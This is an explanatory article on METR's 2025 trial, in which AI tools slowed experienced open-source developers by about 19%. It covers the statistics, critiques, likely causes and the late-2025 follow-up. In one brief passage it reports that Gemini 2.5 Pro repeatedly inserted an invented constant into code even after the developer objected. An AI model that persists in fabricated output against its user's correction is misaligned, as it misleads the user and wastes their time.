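# Why AI tools slowed experienced developers in METR's 2025 trial

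## How the trial was run and how the 19% figure was calculated

In early 2025 the research nonprofit METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research) ran a randomized trial to measure how AI tools change the speed of experienced developers. Sixteen developers completed 246 tasks on software projects they already knew well, and METR randomly chose for each task whether the developer could use AI. In July, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reported that tasks took about 19% longer when developers could use AI. The developers had expected AI to make them faster and believed afterwards that it had.

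METR mostly tests AI models for dangerous abilities. It studies programmers because it worries that AI could speed up AI research, producing better AI that speeds up the research further. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) describes tracking this possibility as a top priority. The 19% figure applies to the tools of February to June 2025, and METR (2026) thinks developers probably gain more from later ones.

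### Repositories, issues and pull requests

All sixteen developers work on open-source software, which means programs whose code anyone may read and offer to improve. A project's repository contains its code, documentation and history, and each saved change to it is a commit. The people involved in a project keep a list of issues, which are tasks such as fixing a bug or adding a feature. After dealing with an issue, a developer submits a pull request, which is a proposal to change the repository. Usually a second developer then reads and tests the change, perhaps asks for corrections, and merges it.

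In one issue from the trial, a tool that splits text into sentences counted each extra exclamation mark in "HAPPY BIRTHDAY!!!" as a separate sentence. The developer forecast that the fix would take an hour without AI and 45 minutes with it. The coin flip assigned the issue to the no-AI condition, and the developer fixed it in 24 minutes, with nothing to redo after review.

When participants were allowed to use AI, most used Cursor, a variant of the popular code editor Visual Studio Code with language models built in. Cursor suggests code as the developer types. The developer can also describe a change in plain English, and the model will search the repository, edit files and run commands, then show its edits for the developer to accept or reject.

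### The design

METR looked for participants through its professional networks, online forums and the profiles of active GitHub contributors. Fifty-one developers filled in a first survey, and METR narrowed them down to about 20. The 16 developers in the analysis had on average spent 5 years on their repositories and made 1,500 commits to them. METR excluded three others, two because their projects had paused and one for widespread cheating.

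Each developer listed real issues that they already wanted to resolve, ideally small enough to finish within two hours, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. METR then flipped a simulated coin for each issue to decide whether AI was allowed. On AI-allowed issues, developers could use any AI tool or none. On AI-disallowed issues, they could not use generative AI, including language-model autocomplete, but could still use ordinary search engines. They finished 136 AI-allowed issues and 110 AI-disallowed ones, an imbalance consistent with a fair coin (p = 0.10).

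The best feature of the design is that each task was written down before it was randomly assigned to allow or forbid AI. Several earlier field studies counted lines of code, commits or pull requests. AI can raise all of these without more work getting done, since code can be wordier and one pull request can be split into three. The tools were also current. Most issues date from February and March 2025, and the developers relied mainly on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet. In *METR's AI productivity study is really good*, the software engineer Sean Goedecke praised that choice because so many studies of AI test outdated models.

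METR paid developers $150 an hour. It decided against a bonus for each finished issue, which might have tempted them to split their issues or lower their standards. The developers reported their own times, counting only active work: first the time up to the pull request, then any time spent on changes the reviewer requested. They usually recorded their screens as well. Domenic Denicola, who took part as the maintainer of jsdom, a web browser engine written in JavaScript, worked on weekends over about a month and recorded 31.25 hours. He wrote that he avoided switching to other browser tabs because "someone was always watching".

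### From completion times to 19%

Dividing the average time of the AI-allowed issues by the average time of the others gives a slowdown of 34%. Becker and colleagues prefer a lower figure because random assignment happened to put slightly harder issues in the AI-allowed group. Developers had forecast that those issues would take 116 minutes on average without AI, against 106 for the rest. Such a gap could easily arise by chance (p = 0.28), but it means the AI-allowed issues were expected to take about 9% longer even without AI. Dividing that difference out of the raw ratio alone lowers the slowdown to roughly 22%.

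The published estimate comes from a regression, which makes this sort of correction issue by issue:

log T = α + β·AI + δ·log F + ε

T is the actual time an issue took, and F is the developer's forecast for the same issue without AI. The variable AI equals 1 if AI was allowed on the issue and 0 if it was not. The constant α sets the general level. The coefficient δ measures how actual times grow with forecast times. If δ is 1, an issue with twice the forecast takes twice as long on average, and if δ is smaller, it takes less than twice as long. The error term ε covers whatever the developer did not foresee in the forecast. The coefficient β is the effect of allowing AI.

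Using the forecasts this way is safe because developers made them before the coin flip, so its result cannot have influenced them. It is also useful because issues differ enormously in size, and the forecasts account for part of that variation (forecast and actual times without AI have a correlation of 0.59). A good deal of noise remains. For example, Denicola forecast 30 minutes for an AI-allowed issue that took 4 hours and 7 minutes, and 20 minutes for an AI-disallowed bug fix that took 6 minutes.

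The logarithms are there because a percentage effect multiplies. Without them the equation reads

T = e^α × e^(β·AI) × F^δ × e^ε

and changing AI from 0 to 1 multiplies the expected time by e^β, whether the issue is short or long. *Modelling variation in the METR uplift study*, an outside reanalysis on the forum LessWrong, gives the numbers on the logarithmic scale: the reanalysis puts β at about 0.174, with a standard error of about 0.08. Since e^0.174 = 1.19, an issue that would have taken 100 minutes without AI takes 119 with it.

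The 95% confidence interval for β extends 1.96 standard errors, or about 0.155, to either side of the estimate, from 0.019 to 0.329. Converting both ends in the same way gives e^0.019 = 1.02 and e^0.329 = 1.39, or a slowdown of between 2% and 39%. The upper end is further from 19% than the lower end because e^x rises faster as x increases. If the assumptions hold, 95% of intervals built this way contain the true effect.

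The conversion to 19% assumes that the leftover variation ε is equally wide in both conditions. If AI instead makes completion times more variable as well as longer, with a few issues taking far longer than the rest, e^β would understate the increase in average minutes, because logarithms reduce the influence of very long times. This could partly explain why the raw ratio stays above 19% even after a correction for difficulty.

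Becker and colleagues also estimated the effect for each developer separately and found that 12 of the 16 (75%) were slower with AI. These individual estimates are shaky because each is based on at most 28 completed issues, and one is based on only two.

### Checks on the measurement and the method

Developers reported their own times and might have logged them more generously in one condition than in the other. For the issues with usable screen recordings, Becker and colleagues replaced the reported times with the length of the recordings and found a slowdown of 25%, compared with 24% from the developers' reports for the same issues. Biased timekeeping is therefore unlikely to explain the result, although many developers did not record small changes after review.

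About 12% of the issues, 27 in all, had not gone through review by the end of the study. For these, METR filled in the average post-review time of the relevant condition, which was 15 minutes with AI and 9 without. To see how much this could matter, Becker and colleagues made a deliberately extreme assumption, adding an hour of work to every unreviewed issue in one condition and none to those in the other, and then did the reverse. The slowdown was 14% in one case and 23% in the other. In a separate check, it was 20% when they left out 25 early issues that METR had randomized by a different scheme.

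Becker and colleagues also changed the regression equation. One version dropped the forecast, another used the forecast with AI instead of the one without, and a third gave each developer a separate baseline. They describe the results of these regressions and of the raw ratio as similar. That understates the gap between the raw ratio's 34% and the main estimate of 19%, but every method found a slowdown.

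The right width for the interval is harder to settle. The interval of 2% to 39% uses HC3 standard errors, which remain valid when some issues are much less predictable than others but don't account for similarities between issues from the same developer. Standard errors that group issues by developer do account for this, and they gave similar intervals. A hierarchical bootstrap gave a "somewhat wider" one. This method draws sixteen developers at random from the original sixteen, so some may appear more than once and others not at all. It then draws at random from each selected developer's issues, recalculates the effect, and repeats the procedure many times.

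A standard error about 12% larger than the published one would bring zero inside the interval. Whether to use the wider interval depends on the question. The narrower one is defensible for the effect on these particular developers, who were not randomly sampled from any population, because the chance variation then comes mainly from the random assignment of tasks. Becker and colleagues make this argument themselves. Treating the sixteen as a sample of experienced developers in general requires the wider interval, and the evidence for a slowdown is then marginal by the usual 95% standard.

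### Recht's objections

The day after the paper came out, the machine-learning researcher Ben Recht (2025) went through its statistical appendix in *Are developers finally out of a job* and concluded that the error bars were "made up". He also disliked calling the study a randomized controlled trial, because it had no control group, only sixteen people who all received both treatments. That complaint is partly about terminology, since METR randomized issues rather than people. Comparing developers with themselves has an advantage when people differ as much as programmers do. But it works cleanly only if the issues are independent of one another, and Recht's main objection is that they were not.

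The developers chose the order of their work after they knew which issues allowed AI. Recht pointed out that a developer may get better at a new tool by the eighth use, or be tired by the fourth task of the day, so the time for one issue depends partly on what came before it. Trial statisticians call this interference. The standard analysis assumes there is none. This is called the stable unit treatment value assumption, under which each unit's outcome depends only on its own treatment.

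Denicola's list of his 19 tasks, in the order he did them, shows how this can happen. He split one job, finishing another person's draft code for basic SVG graphics, into two halves, and was randomly assigned to have AI allowed for one half and not the other. He could use whatever he learned on the first half when he did the second. Also, seven of his nine AI-allowed tasks were among the first eleven, while six of the last eight were AI-disallowed. If he was getting back into practice with the code over those weeks, the AI-disallowed tasks benefited more. Such an imbalance can easily arise by chance, and another developer's order may have leaned the other way, but with sixteen developers these imbalances are not guaranteed to cancel out.

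Randomization answers only part of this objection. It prevents hard issues from ending up in the AI-allowed group except by bad luck, but it doesn't control what developers do once they have seen the assignments. Becker and colleagues suggest that developers may have done the AI-disallowed issues first, while they were fresh, which would make AI look worse than it is. None of the developers reported doing so, but METR could not observe enough of their work to rule it out. METR has a better answer to Recht's example of learning, since the slowdown stays about the same when the analysis skips up to each developer's first eight AI-allowed issues.

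Recht also objected that the regression has a single β, as if AI changed every developer's speed by the same percentage. The separate estimates for each developer suggest that it didn't. But β can still be read as an average effect over the issues in the trial, which can be estimated because of random assignment even when the effects differ. A related complaint, that the model assumes the same amount of random variation for every issue, applied to the interval in the first version of the paper. The revised version uses HC3 standard errors, which don't need that assumption, and the interval hardly changed.

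A standard error doesn't measure how much the average would change with other developers and other projects. The LessWrong reanalysis tried to account for this by using the typical variation between studies in collections of medical and economic trials. The estimate for METR's own trial barely changed, but the probability that AI slows developers down on average across such studies was only 66% to 79%, depending on the assumptions. These percentages reflect the medical and economic trials more than they reflect programming, because a single experiment contains no information on how experiments differ, but they are still a good reason not to treat 19% as a constant.

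Recht would have been content with the mean and standard deviation of the times in each condition, plus a public file listing developer, condition and time, so that others could run their own checks. METR has published its data, and Alex Reinhart (2025) turned them into a statistics exercise at Carnegie Mellon University, *Effect of AI on programming productivity*, in which he asks students whether the effect of AI should vary by developer. His version of the file has a row for each of the 246 issues and includes the forecasts as well as the three columns Recht wanted. It has no column for the order or date of the work, so it can't be used to settle the objection about task order. The plain comparison of means gives a slowdown of 34%, which is larger than the estimate from the regression that Recht distrusts.

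Finally, he argues, crediting Akhil Rao, that the confidence interval nearly touches zero and that such results tend to be fragile. Only more data could resolve this concern, since neither the random assignment nor the published data addresses it. METR largely agrees. In a post on how it communicates its research, METR (2025) called the claim that AI slows developers down "less statistically robust" than the finding that people misjudge how AI affects their speed, and said it had considered putting the misjudgement first.

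## The five factors METR judged likely to have slowed developers

Random assignment can show that allowing AI lengthened the work, but not why. Becker and colleagues therefore listed 21 features of the trial that might have contributed to the slowdown, and looked for evidence on each in surveys, interviews, screen recordings and comparisons between groups of issues. They judged five factors likely to have contributed and six unlikely, and found the evidence on the other ten mixed, unclear or missing.

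The five likely factors are developers' over-optimism about AI, their familiarity with the repositories, the size and complexity of those repositories, the low reliability of AI output, and tacit context, which is maintainers' unwritten knowledge of a repository. Over-optimism can explain why developers kept using AI when they were free to stop. It can't explain why using AI slowed them down, but the other four factors might.

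Becker and colleagues describe this whole analysis as "speculative, suggestive evidence", mainly because the trial was too small to compare groups of issues reliably. For such a comparison they extend the regression with a variable X, which equals 1 for one group (familiar tasks, say) and 0 for the other:

log T = α + β₁·AI + β₂·X + β₃·(AI × X) + δ·log F + ε

The effect of allowing AI is β₁ in the group where X is 0 and β₁ + β₃ in the group where X is 1, so β₃ is the difference between them. The overall effect is about 0.174 on the logarithmic scale, with a standard error of about 0.08. If X splits the issues into equal halves, the standard error is about 0.11 within each half and 0.16 for the difference. To be statistically significant, a difference would have to exceed roughly 0.31, nearly twice the overall effect. Comparisons this weak will miss many real differences, and making many of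 them will also produce some large differences by chance.

### Familiarity

The slowdown was greater on issues where developers had high prior exposure to the type of task and on issues where they had low need for external resources. Developers rated each issue on both scales before METR randomized it. "Prior task exposure" ran from 1, for a type of task they had never done, to 5, for one in which they were expert, and Becker and colleagues counted anything above 3 as high. "External resource needs" ran from 1, for a task that would require extensive documentation or searching, to 3, for one they could complete from memory, so a high score meant a low need. The paper's text appears to swap these labels where it describes the cut-off, but the caption of the results chart matches the scale developers saw.

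METR has these ratings for only the later half of the issues. By the same rough calculation, a difference between groups would have to reach about 0.44 to be significant. For example, if AI made no difference to the time unfamiliar tasks took, it would have to lengthen familiar ones by about 55%. The two ratings are also related, since an expert in a type of task seldom needs to look things up. Becker and colleagues call the evidence "moderate", which seems too strong.

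Developers' own accounts suggest that AI helped more when they were less familiar with the work. One developer was using Git hooks (scripts that run automatically at points such as when a commit is saved) for the first time and thought the job would have taken three hours longer without AI. Another learned from Cursor about a useful test function in their own repository. By contrast, a developer said that no agent could outdo the dedicated maintainer of a very specialized part of the code. A maintainer who already knows which lines to change can often edit them faster than they can describe the change to a model and check the result.

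Every participant knew their repository well, so the trial contains no unfamiliar repositories for comparison, and Becker and colleagues have to look to earlier experiments. In *How much does AI impact development speed?*, Paradis, Grey and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned 96 Google engineers to work with or without three AI features. All of them had to add the same service for logging messages, starting from ten files of code they did not know. They took 96 minutes on average with AI and 114 without. After controlling for seniority and other differences between the engineers, Paradis and colleagues estimated that AI made them 21% faster, with a 95% confidence interval from about 40% faster to 3% slower.

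That interval barely overlaps METR's, which runs from 2% to 39% slower, so the effects probably differ. But the experiments differ in much more than developers' familiarity with the code. The Google engineers had code completion and short editing commands rather than an agent like Cursor's, and their task was finished once the tests passed, with no code review. Senior engineers seemed to gain more from AI than junior ones, although this difference was far from significant (p = 0.71). If it is real, general skill doesn't stop developers from benefiting, and METR's explanation has to depend on knowledge of the particular code.

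### Large and complex repositories

The repositories in the trial averaged more than 1.1 million lines of code and were about ten years old. In such a repository, a small change can depend on code in many other places, and the model is usually given only part of the code. In *Not So Fast*, a commentary written with early access to METR's paper, Newman (2025) suggests that the tools may contribute to this problem, because some save money and time by limiting how much code they send to the model.

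The direct evidence comes from developers' reports. One thought a code reorganization had been too big for AI, which "introduced as many errors as it fixed". Another watched Cursor edit unrelated parts of a file and blamed the file's length. Large changes and long files can occur in small repositories too.

The repositories ranged from tens of thousands of lines to 8 million, but Becker and colleagues don't estimate how the slowdown varied with size. Such an estimate would be hard to interpret, because most repositories had only one participant, so any difference between repositories could equally be due to the developers. They instead argue that size contributed to the slowdown by comparing their results with other studies, including an experiment in which developers wrote a basic web server from scratch and finished 56% faster with AI. They make the same kind of comparison to argue that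 developers' familiarity with their repositories contributed, but it can't separate the two factors, because METR's participants worked on large repositories and had long experience with them.

### Unreliable output

Developers accepted fewer than 44% of the code changes that Cursor generated, excluding three developers who used their own subscriptions. Newman adds that the figure counts autocomplete suggestions as well as the agent's changes, which makes it a poor guide to lost time. Ignoring a suggested line takes a second or two, whereas one developer spent at least an hour trying to solve an issue with AI before undoing all the changes and starting again by hand.

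Unreliable output can take more time than it saves. Suppose each attempt takes c minutes to prompt, wait for and check, a proportion p of attempts are usable, and each usable attempt saves s minutes of the developer's own work. AI then saves time on average only when p × s is greater than c. With p at 0.44 and c at 10 minutes, each usable attempt would have to save more than about 23 minutes.

Any time spent tidying accepted code reduces the time that code saves. In the exit survey, 75% of developers said they read every line of AI-generated code, all said they had to modify it, and 56% said they often had to make major changes. Developers therefore had a lot of checking to do, but METR has no comparable figures from a setting where AI saved time. Acceptance rates could be low there too, with developers still gaining because the accepted code saves them more time.

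### Where the time went

METR used the screen recordings to see what developers did with the extra time. It paid people who knew both programming and Cursor to label each stretch of video, to within about ten seconds, using 27 categories such as writing code, running tests and waiting for AI. Of the 128 recordings they labelled, METR removed those with cheating, long faults in the video or a large mismatch with the developer's reported time. This left 74 recordings totalling 84 hours, and 44 of them were of AI-allowed issues.

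| Activity | Change when developers could use AI |
|---|---|
| Writing code | Smaller share of time |
| Reading and searching for information | Smaller share of time |
| Reviewing and cleaning up AI output | About 9% of time |
| Waiting for AI output | About 4% of time |
| Writing prompts | Additional activity |
| Idle or unrelated activity | Somewhat larger share of time |

On an issue that takes 119 minutes with AI instead of 100 without, reviewing and cleaning up AI output (9% of the time) would take about 11 minutes, and waiting for it (4%) about 5. Together these would add about 16 minutes. Prompting and extra idle time would add more, while less coding and searching would reduce the total. The slowdown is the net effect of these changes, so no single activity accounts for it.

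Waiting for AI may have slowed developers more than the 4% suggests. Newman calculated that developers were idle for considerably more minutes on AI-allowed issues, and suggested that waiting breaks their concentration. One participant said he spent time on Twitter while AI generated code. Ruben Bloom, who took part as a developer of the forum LessWrong, wrote in *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study* that he used to look at social media while a prompt ran and stay there long after it finished, but did this much less during the trial. Other developers said waiting hardly affected them, and Becker and colleagues list it among the factors with an unclear effect.

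The labelled recordings are also a skewed sample. Labelling took so long that METR had the shorter recordings done first, and according to Newman, many of the issues with the largest slowdowns are missing as a result. The time budget is therefore least informative about the largest slowdowns, which most need explaining.

Cat Hicks, a psychologist who works with software teams and one of the critics recommended in Third Bit's *No Satisfaction* (2025), questioned the labels. She found it unclear how METR had chosen the categories and thought some overlapped, because reviewing AI output is a form of reading and waiting for AI sounds much like being idle. She also noted that METR wanted labellers with experience in programming rather than behavioural research.

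Her objection weakens the account of what AI replaced, but it doesn't affect the 19%, which comes from total times. If a developer reads the model's code instead of existing code, the chart shows less reading and more reviewing, although the activity is much the same. METR's instructions also put tidying AI code, such as fixing its spacing or making minor refactors, in a separate category from writing code. Some of the apparent fall in reading and coding may therefore reflect how the activities were labeled.

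### Tacit context and quality standards

Maintainers know a good deal about their repositories that isn't documented. In one interview, a developer described a line of code that looked unnecessary but had to stay because it handled an odd backward-compatibility case. The developer knew this from familiarity with the data that would pass through the code. The model did not have that information, and the developer found it very hard to supply in a prompt. Another developer compared AI to a new contributor and complained that it made edits in the wrong place.

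Becker and colleagues count tacit context as both an advantage for the developers and a handicap for AI. The evidence again comes from what developers said. METR did not ask them to rate how much unwritten knowledge each issue required, so no one can check whether the slowdown was greater on issues that required more.

Newman considers the projects' style rules one of the main reasons for the result, but METR's table does not list strict quality standards as a separate factor. The rules can slow developers in two ways. Code that works but breaks them needs cleaning up, which adds to the time lost to unreliable output, and some of the rules are known only to the maintainers, which makes them part of the tacit context.

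Bloom gives a small example of the first. He lost time correcting AI code that used the operator `||` where his project preferred `??`. Both supply a fallback value in JavaScript, but `||` also replaces legitimate values such as zero. He thought stored instructions to the model could have prevented many of these corrections, and admitted he had been lazy about writing them.

### From working code to mergeable code

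If quality standards matter this much, AI should often produce code that works but that a maintainer would not accept. METR's *Research Update* describes an August 2025 test of this on 18 issues from two of the trial's repositories. Claude 3.7 Sonnet tried to resolve each issue as an agent, without human help. METR then ran the agent's code against tests it had not seen, which the developers who originally resolved the issues had written for their own solutions.

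The agent passed all the tests in 38% (±19 percentage points) of its attempts. METR examined 15 of its pull requests by hand, one per issue, and found none that could be merged as it stood. Four of the 15 had passed the tests. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor or missing documentation, and three broke formatting or type rules. One also had an error in its core function that the tests had missed.

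These faults support the argument about standards better than the one about tacit context. METR had checked the issues and believed an agent could solve them without private knowledge, because both projects are well documented and their discussions are public. Most of what the agent left out was ordinary, visible work. Unwritten knowledge may matter more in repositories with poorer documentation.

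METR estimated that the four pull requests that passed would need an average of 26 minutes of repair, and that the average across all 15 would be 42 minutes. The original developers had taken about 78 minutes per issue. On these figures, a developer could apparently save time by starting from the agent's draft, whereas the trial found a slowdown. Prompting, waiting and finding the faults might take up the time saved, or the estimates might be too low. METR's staff called the estimates very rough, and made them by comparing each draft with the finished human solution, which a developer working on a new issue doesn't have. The study therefore shows that AI drafts needed substantial extra work, but not that this work was enough to cause a slowdown.

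Developers in the trial seem to have made most of the repairs before submitting their work. After review, they spent 15 minutes per issue when AI was allowed and 9 minutes when it was not. Those six extra minutes would be a noticeable part of a 19-minute slowdown, but the difference was not statistically significant. Becker and colleagues saw no obvious difference in the quality of the pull requests, and every developer said they typically submitted only high-quality work.

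Models newer than those in the trial still wrote code that passed automated tests but did not satisfy maintainers. For METR's *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), four maintainers of three open-source projects reviewed 296 pull requests by models released up to September 2025. They did not know whether a person or a model had written each one. The pull requests addressed issues from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark that grades solutions with automated tests, and nearly all had passed. Because maintainers can be inconsistent, METR also gave them human-written changes that the projects had already merged, and they accepted only 68% of those. After adjusting for this, METR found that maintainers would still have rejected about half of the AI pull requests that passed the tests.

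The reviewers' reasons for rejecting the models' code ranged from poor style to bugs and damage to other code. The models had only one attempt, whereas a human contributor can usually respond to a reviewer, and METR thinks better prompting could fix many of the problems. Still, the rejections make the slowdown less puzzling. One reason the slowdown surprised METR was that the best models in early 2025 could already solve 40% to 52% of the benchmark's issues by the automated measure.

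Leaving more of this checking to reviewers can slow reviews down. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) used records from 718 companies to compare those that adopted AI coding tools earlier with those that adopted them later or not at all. Coding agents raised lines added by 30% and pull requests by 23%, but reviews took longer and drew more comments, and a larger share of changes needed revision. The number of issues resolved did not rise significantly, and the estimates rule out an increase of more than 12%.

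Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, also find that human bottlenecks absorb much of the gain from AI. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI and human effort, so if AI work became 10% cheaper relative to human work, the ratio of AI to human effort would rise by only about 2.5%. Neither paper finds that AI slows programmers down, but both point to a burden on reviewers that METR's trial left out, because it counted the time of the developer who wrote each change but not the reviewer's.

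## Other explanations, from inexperience with the tools to who agreed to take part

Many readers looked for causes of the slowdown other than the repositories and the models. Some thought the developers had not yet learned to use Cursor. Others suspected that taking part in a trial had changed how the developers worked, or that the trial had left out the people and tasks that AI helps most.

### Inexperience with Cursor

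Of the participants, 93% had used language models before, most of them for tens to hundreds of hours, but only 44% had used Cursor. METR gave each developer a 30-minute introductory call. It counted developers as trained once they could get Cursor's agent to change a file in their own repository, and could then accept and undo the change. Staff later emailed tips when the recordings showed an easy way to improve, such as pointing the agent to the relevant files.

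The programmer and blogger Simon Willison suspected that this was not enough. He thought that AI tools have a much steeper learning curve than most people expect, and that the developers in the trial were still learning to use them.

If Willison is right, developers who already knew Cursor should have had a smaller slowdown, and everyone's should have shrunk with practice. But Becker and colleagues found a similar slowdown with and without earlier Cursor experience, and it did not clearly fall over the first 50 hours of use. Beyond 50 hours they found a speedup of roughly 25%, which Willison cited as support, but it came from a single developer. After publication, a second developer told METR that they had misreported their experience and had used Cursor for more than 100 hours before the trial. This developer was slower with AI, and including their issues lowers the estimated speedup for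 the most experienced group from 25% to about zero.

These comparisons are as weak as the ones for familiarity, and could detect only very large differences. They are evidence against a learning curve that takes a few dozen hours, but provide little evidence about a longer one.

Nate Rush, who led the trial with Joel Becker, replied to Willison in a comment that Willison reproduced. Rush argued that inexperience does not explain why METR's result was different, because some earlier studies had found speedups among developers with no more experience of their tools. He added that most outside reviewers who raised experience before the result was known had asked only about prompting, which nearly all the developers had done. He accepted that some skills might take hundreds of hours to learn.

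He also pointed out that this is hard to test on experienced AI users, because they may have become worse at programming without AI. Suppose a job takes a developer 100 minutes without AI and 119 with it. After a year of relying on AI, the same developer might need 130 minutes without it but still 119 with it. AI would then appear to cut working time by about 8% in a trial, even though the developer was no faster with AI than before.

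Domenic Denicola, the jsdom maintainer, was new to coding agents because his employer, Google, does not let him use outside tools such as Cursor at work. He still doubted that inexperience mattered much, and thought METR's training and some reading had been plenty. But he never wrote standing instructions for the agent or built extra tools for it, because he didn't think the effort was worthwhile for nine tasks, though he thought it would be if he used agents in his day job. So Cursor may be easy to learn and still work much better after preparation that few people would do for a short trial.

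Developers also used the models sparingly. They used Cursor's agent on 55% of AI-allowed issues and its chat on 48%, and Cursor normally generates no more than a few thousand tokens (short pieces of text) at a time. Running many attempts at once and having another model choose the best would use more tokens. Becker and colleagues think such methods could have helped, but note that earlier studies found speedups without them.

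### Effects of the trial itself

Several developers said that being in a study of AI sometimes led them to use it where it didn't help. METR asked all the developers afterwards whether they had used AI as normal, experimented with it or used it as much as possible. In their summary table, Becker and colleagues list a similar slowdown for overuse and normal use, but in a chart caption they report a greater slowdown among developers who experimented with AI or used it as much as possible. With so few developers in each group, the difference could easily be due to chance, and overuse remains a plausible part of the explanation.

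Denicola, for example, describes treating repetitive tasks as a game in which he tried to get the agent to do everything. He found this more fun than writing similar code over and over, but not faster. One batch of tests took 4 hours and 20 minutes instead of the hour he had forecast. After he had corrected his prompt many times, the agent would produce three or four good tests in a row, then go wrong in some bizarre way, and he would restart the session.

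However, he blamed the models more than the trial. Web standards are close to computer code written in English, so he had expected models to translate them easily. Instead, their output relied on outdated or mistaken information about the standards. Gemini 2.5 Pro kept adding a constant that is not in the standard, with an invented value of 16, even after he objected.

Developers might also have done more on each issue because they had AI. On AI-allowed issues they wrote 47% more lines of code for every hour they had forecast the work would take without AI, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.16). One said he would have put less effort into his Python tools without AI. If the extra time produced better software, the 19% slowdown overstates the loss of productivity. But the extra lines may only reflect wordier code. Developers who said AI had widened the scope of their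 work also had a smaller slowdown than those who said it hadn't, whereas this explanation implies they should have had a larger one.

Hourly pay rewards slow work with or without AI, so it could explain the slowdown only if developers dragged out their work more when they had AI. This is conceivable, since waiting for a model is an easy way to fill paid time. Ruben Bloom, the participant from LessWrong, said he had too much to do to drag out his work, and his pay went to his employer anyway.

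The screen recordings, which kept Denicola from getting distracted, may have mattered more. If being watched makes people unusually focused when they code by hand, but they still lose time waiting for a model, AI will look worse in a trial than in ordinary work. Bloom wasted less time on social media during the trial than usual, so in his case the trial probably made AI look better than it would in ordinary work. He later discovered that Cursor can ring a bell when a prompt finishes, and expected to get much of the lost time back.

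Switching editors does not seem to explain the slowdown. Some developers used Cursor when AI was allowed and a different editor, which they may have known better, when it was not. But among developers who used comparable editors in both conditions, the slowdown was still 24%.

Most developers also kept to the rules. In the labelled recordings, Becker and colleagues found AI use on 3 of 54 AI-disallowed issues, at least once apparently by accident. Developers did not prompt a model on about 16% of the 44 AI-allowed issues. The share of issues with AI use therefore differed by about 78 percentage points between the conditions, not 100, which normally shrinks the measured effect. If permission to use AI affected how long issues took only through this use, dividing the logarithmic effect of 0.174 by 0.78 gives 0.22, or a slowdown of about 25% where permission led developers to use AI.

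Unfinished issues could have biased the result more. If developers gave up on hard issues because they couldn't use AI, the AI-disallowed group would be left with easier ones, making AI look slower. But only three developers failed to finish AI-disallowed issues, seven in total, and four failed to finish six AI-allowed ones. Among developers with no such failures, the slowdown was 21%. Developers deliberately dropped another 24 issues, 11 of them because they proved too hard. They said the AI rules didn't affect these decisions, and METR found no sign of a connection when it reviewed the issues.

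### Who and what the trial left out

Becker and colleagues (2025) raised the possibility that developers who rely heavily on AI may have been less willing to join a trial that barred them from using it on half of their tasks. Nobody mentioned this concern during recruitment, but one participant said afterwards that the restriction would probably keep them out of a future study.

The choice of tasks may have mattered too. The two-hour guideline favoured small jobs, and one developer described his issues as ordinary work "sampled from the small end". Bloom held back tasks that seemed too important or daunting to risk doing without AI. He also left out large, open-ended projects, which were harder to describe as issues and on which he thought AI might have helped more. Joel Becker told the podcast Latent Space in February 2026 that developers in the first trial "basically were giving us all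 of their issues", although Bloom was at least one exception.

### The experiment begun in August 2025

Selection became a much bigger problem when METR repeated the experiment with newer tools. By then, many developers had begun using agents such as Claude Code and Codex. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) reported data from 57 developers, who worked on more than 800 tasks in 143 repositories. Ten of the developers had been in the first trial. METR paid $50 an hour, down from $150 in the first trial.

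| Developers | Change in time when AI was allowed | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| First trial, early 2025 (16) | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Returning developers, late 2025 (10) | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| New recruits, late 2025 (47) | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Both later intervals include zero, but METR thinks the estimates probably understate the benefit of AI. More developers were refusing to work without AI on half of their tasks, and 30% to 50% of those surveyed said they were withholding some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One developer avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI but 20 hours without it.

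For example, a developer might have ten tasks that would each take 100 minutes without AI. If AI halves the time on five of them and makes no difference to the other five, it saves 25% overall. If the developer withholds three of the tasks that AI would speed up, only two of the remaining seven benefit, and the measured saving falls to 14%. Random assignment can't correct this, because it happens after the developer has chosen which tasks to submit.

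METR believes the bias is limited because selection affected only a minority of developers and tasks. It attributes the selection more to developers' rising expectations of AI than to the pay cut, though it thinks both contributed. Some developers were also less likely to finish tasks once they learned that they couldn't use AI, and one finished none of those tasks. In the first trial, such failures had been rare and evenly balanced.

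Agents also made it harder to measure how long a task takes. Suppose a developer spends ten minutes instructing an agent, works on something else for 40 minutes, and then reviews the result for ten. The task took 20 minutes of attention over an hour. Reporting the full hour would hide a speedup, but reporting 20 minutes ignores that switching between tasks may slow down the other one. If AI is forbidden on the other task, that delay makes AI look better than it is. Becker told Latent Space that few developers worked this way in March 2025. Denicola said after the first trial that, to be as productive as possible, he would now run all nine of his AI-allowed tasks at once.

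People also take on different work when they have agents. Becker mentioned side projects that he would never have started without AI. The speedup over doing them by hand is enormous, but he had not thought them worth the effort before.

### How much speedup might be missing

Withholding tasks hides a speedup only if developers can tell, at least roughly, where AI will help. A blogger, TFD (2026), tested this with METR's data in *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*. The speedup was 6% overall, 12% on tasks that developers had forecast would take at least an hour less with AI, and 5% on the rest. Similarly, the first trial showed no slowdown on issues where developers expected to save at least a third of their time.

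The withheld tasks probably had an above-average speedup, then, but the difference between 12% and 5% does not reliably show how far above average it was. TFD chose the one-hour cut-off after some experimentation, partly because it gave a larger difference, and did not calculate the uncertainty.

TFD also estimated the effect for each developer, the largest being a 25% speedup, and then roughly adjusted for selection. The adjustment assumes that half of the tasks and half of the developers are missing, that the missing tasks have a speedup seven percentage points higher, and that the missing developers all resemble the one with the largest speedup. The result is a speedup of about 20%. TFD deliberately chose assumptions that favour a high figure and does not offer it as a best guess. The figure isn't an upper limit either, since a task that takes two hours with AI instead of 20 has a speedup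 of 90%.

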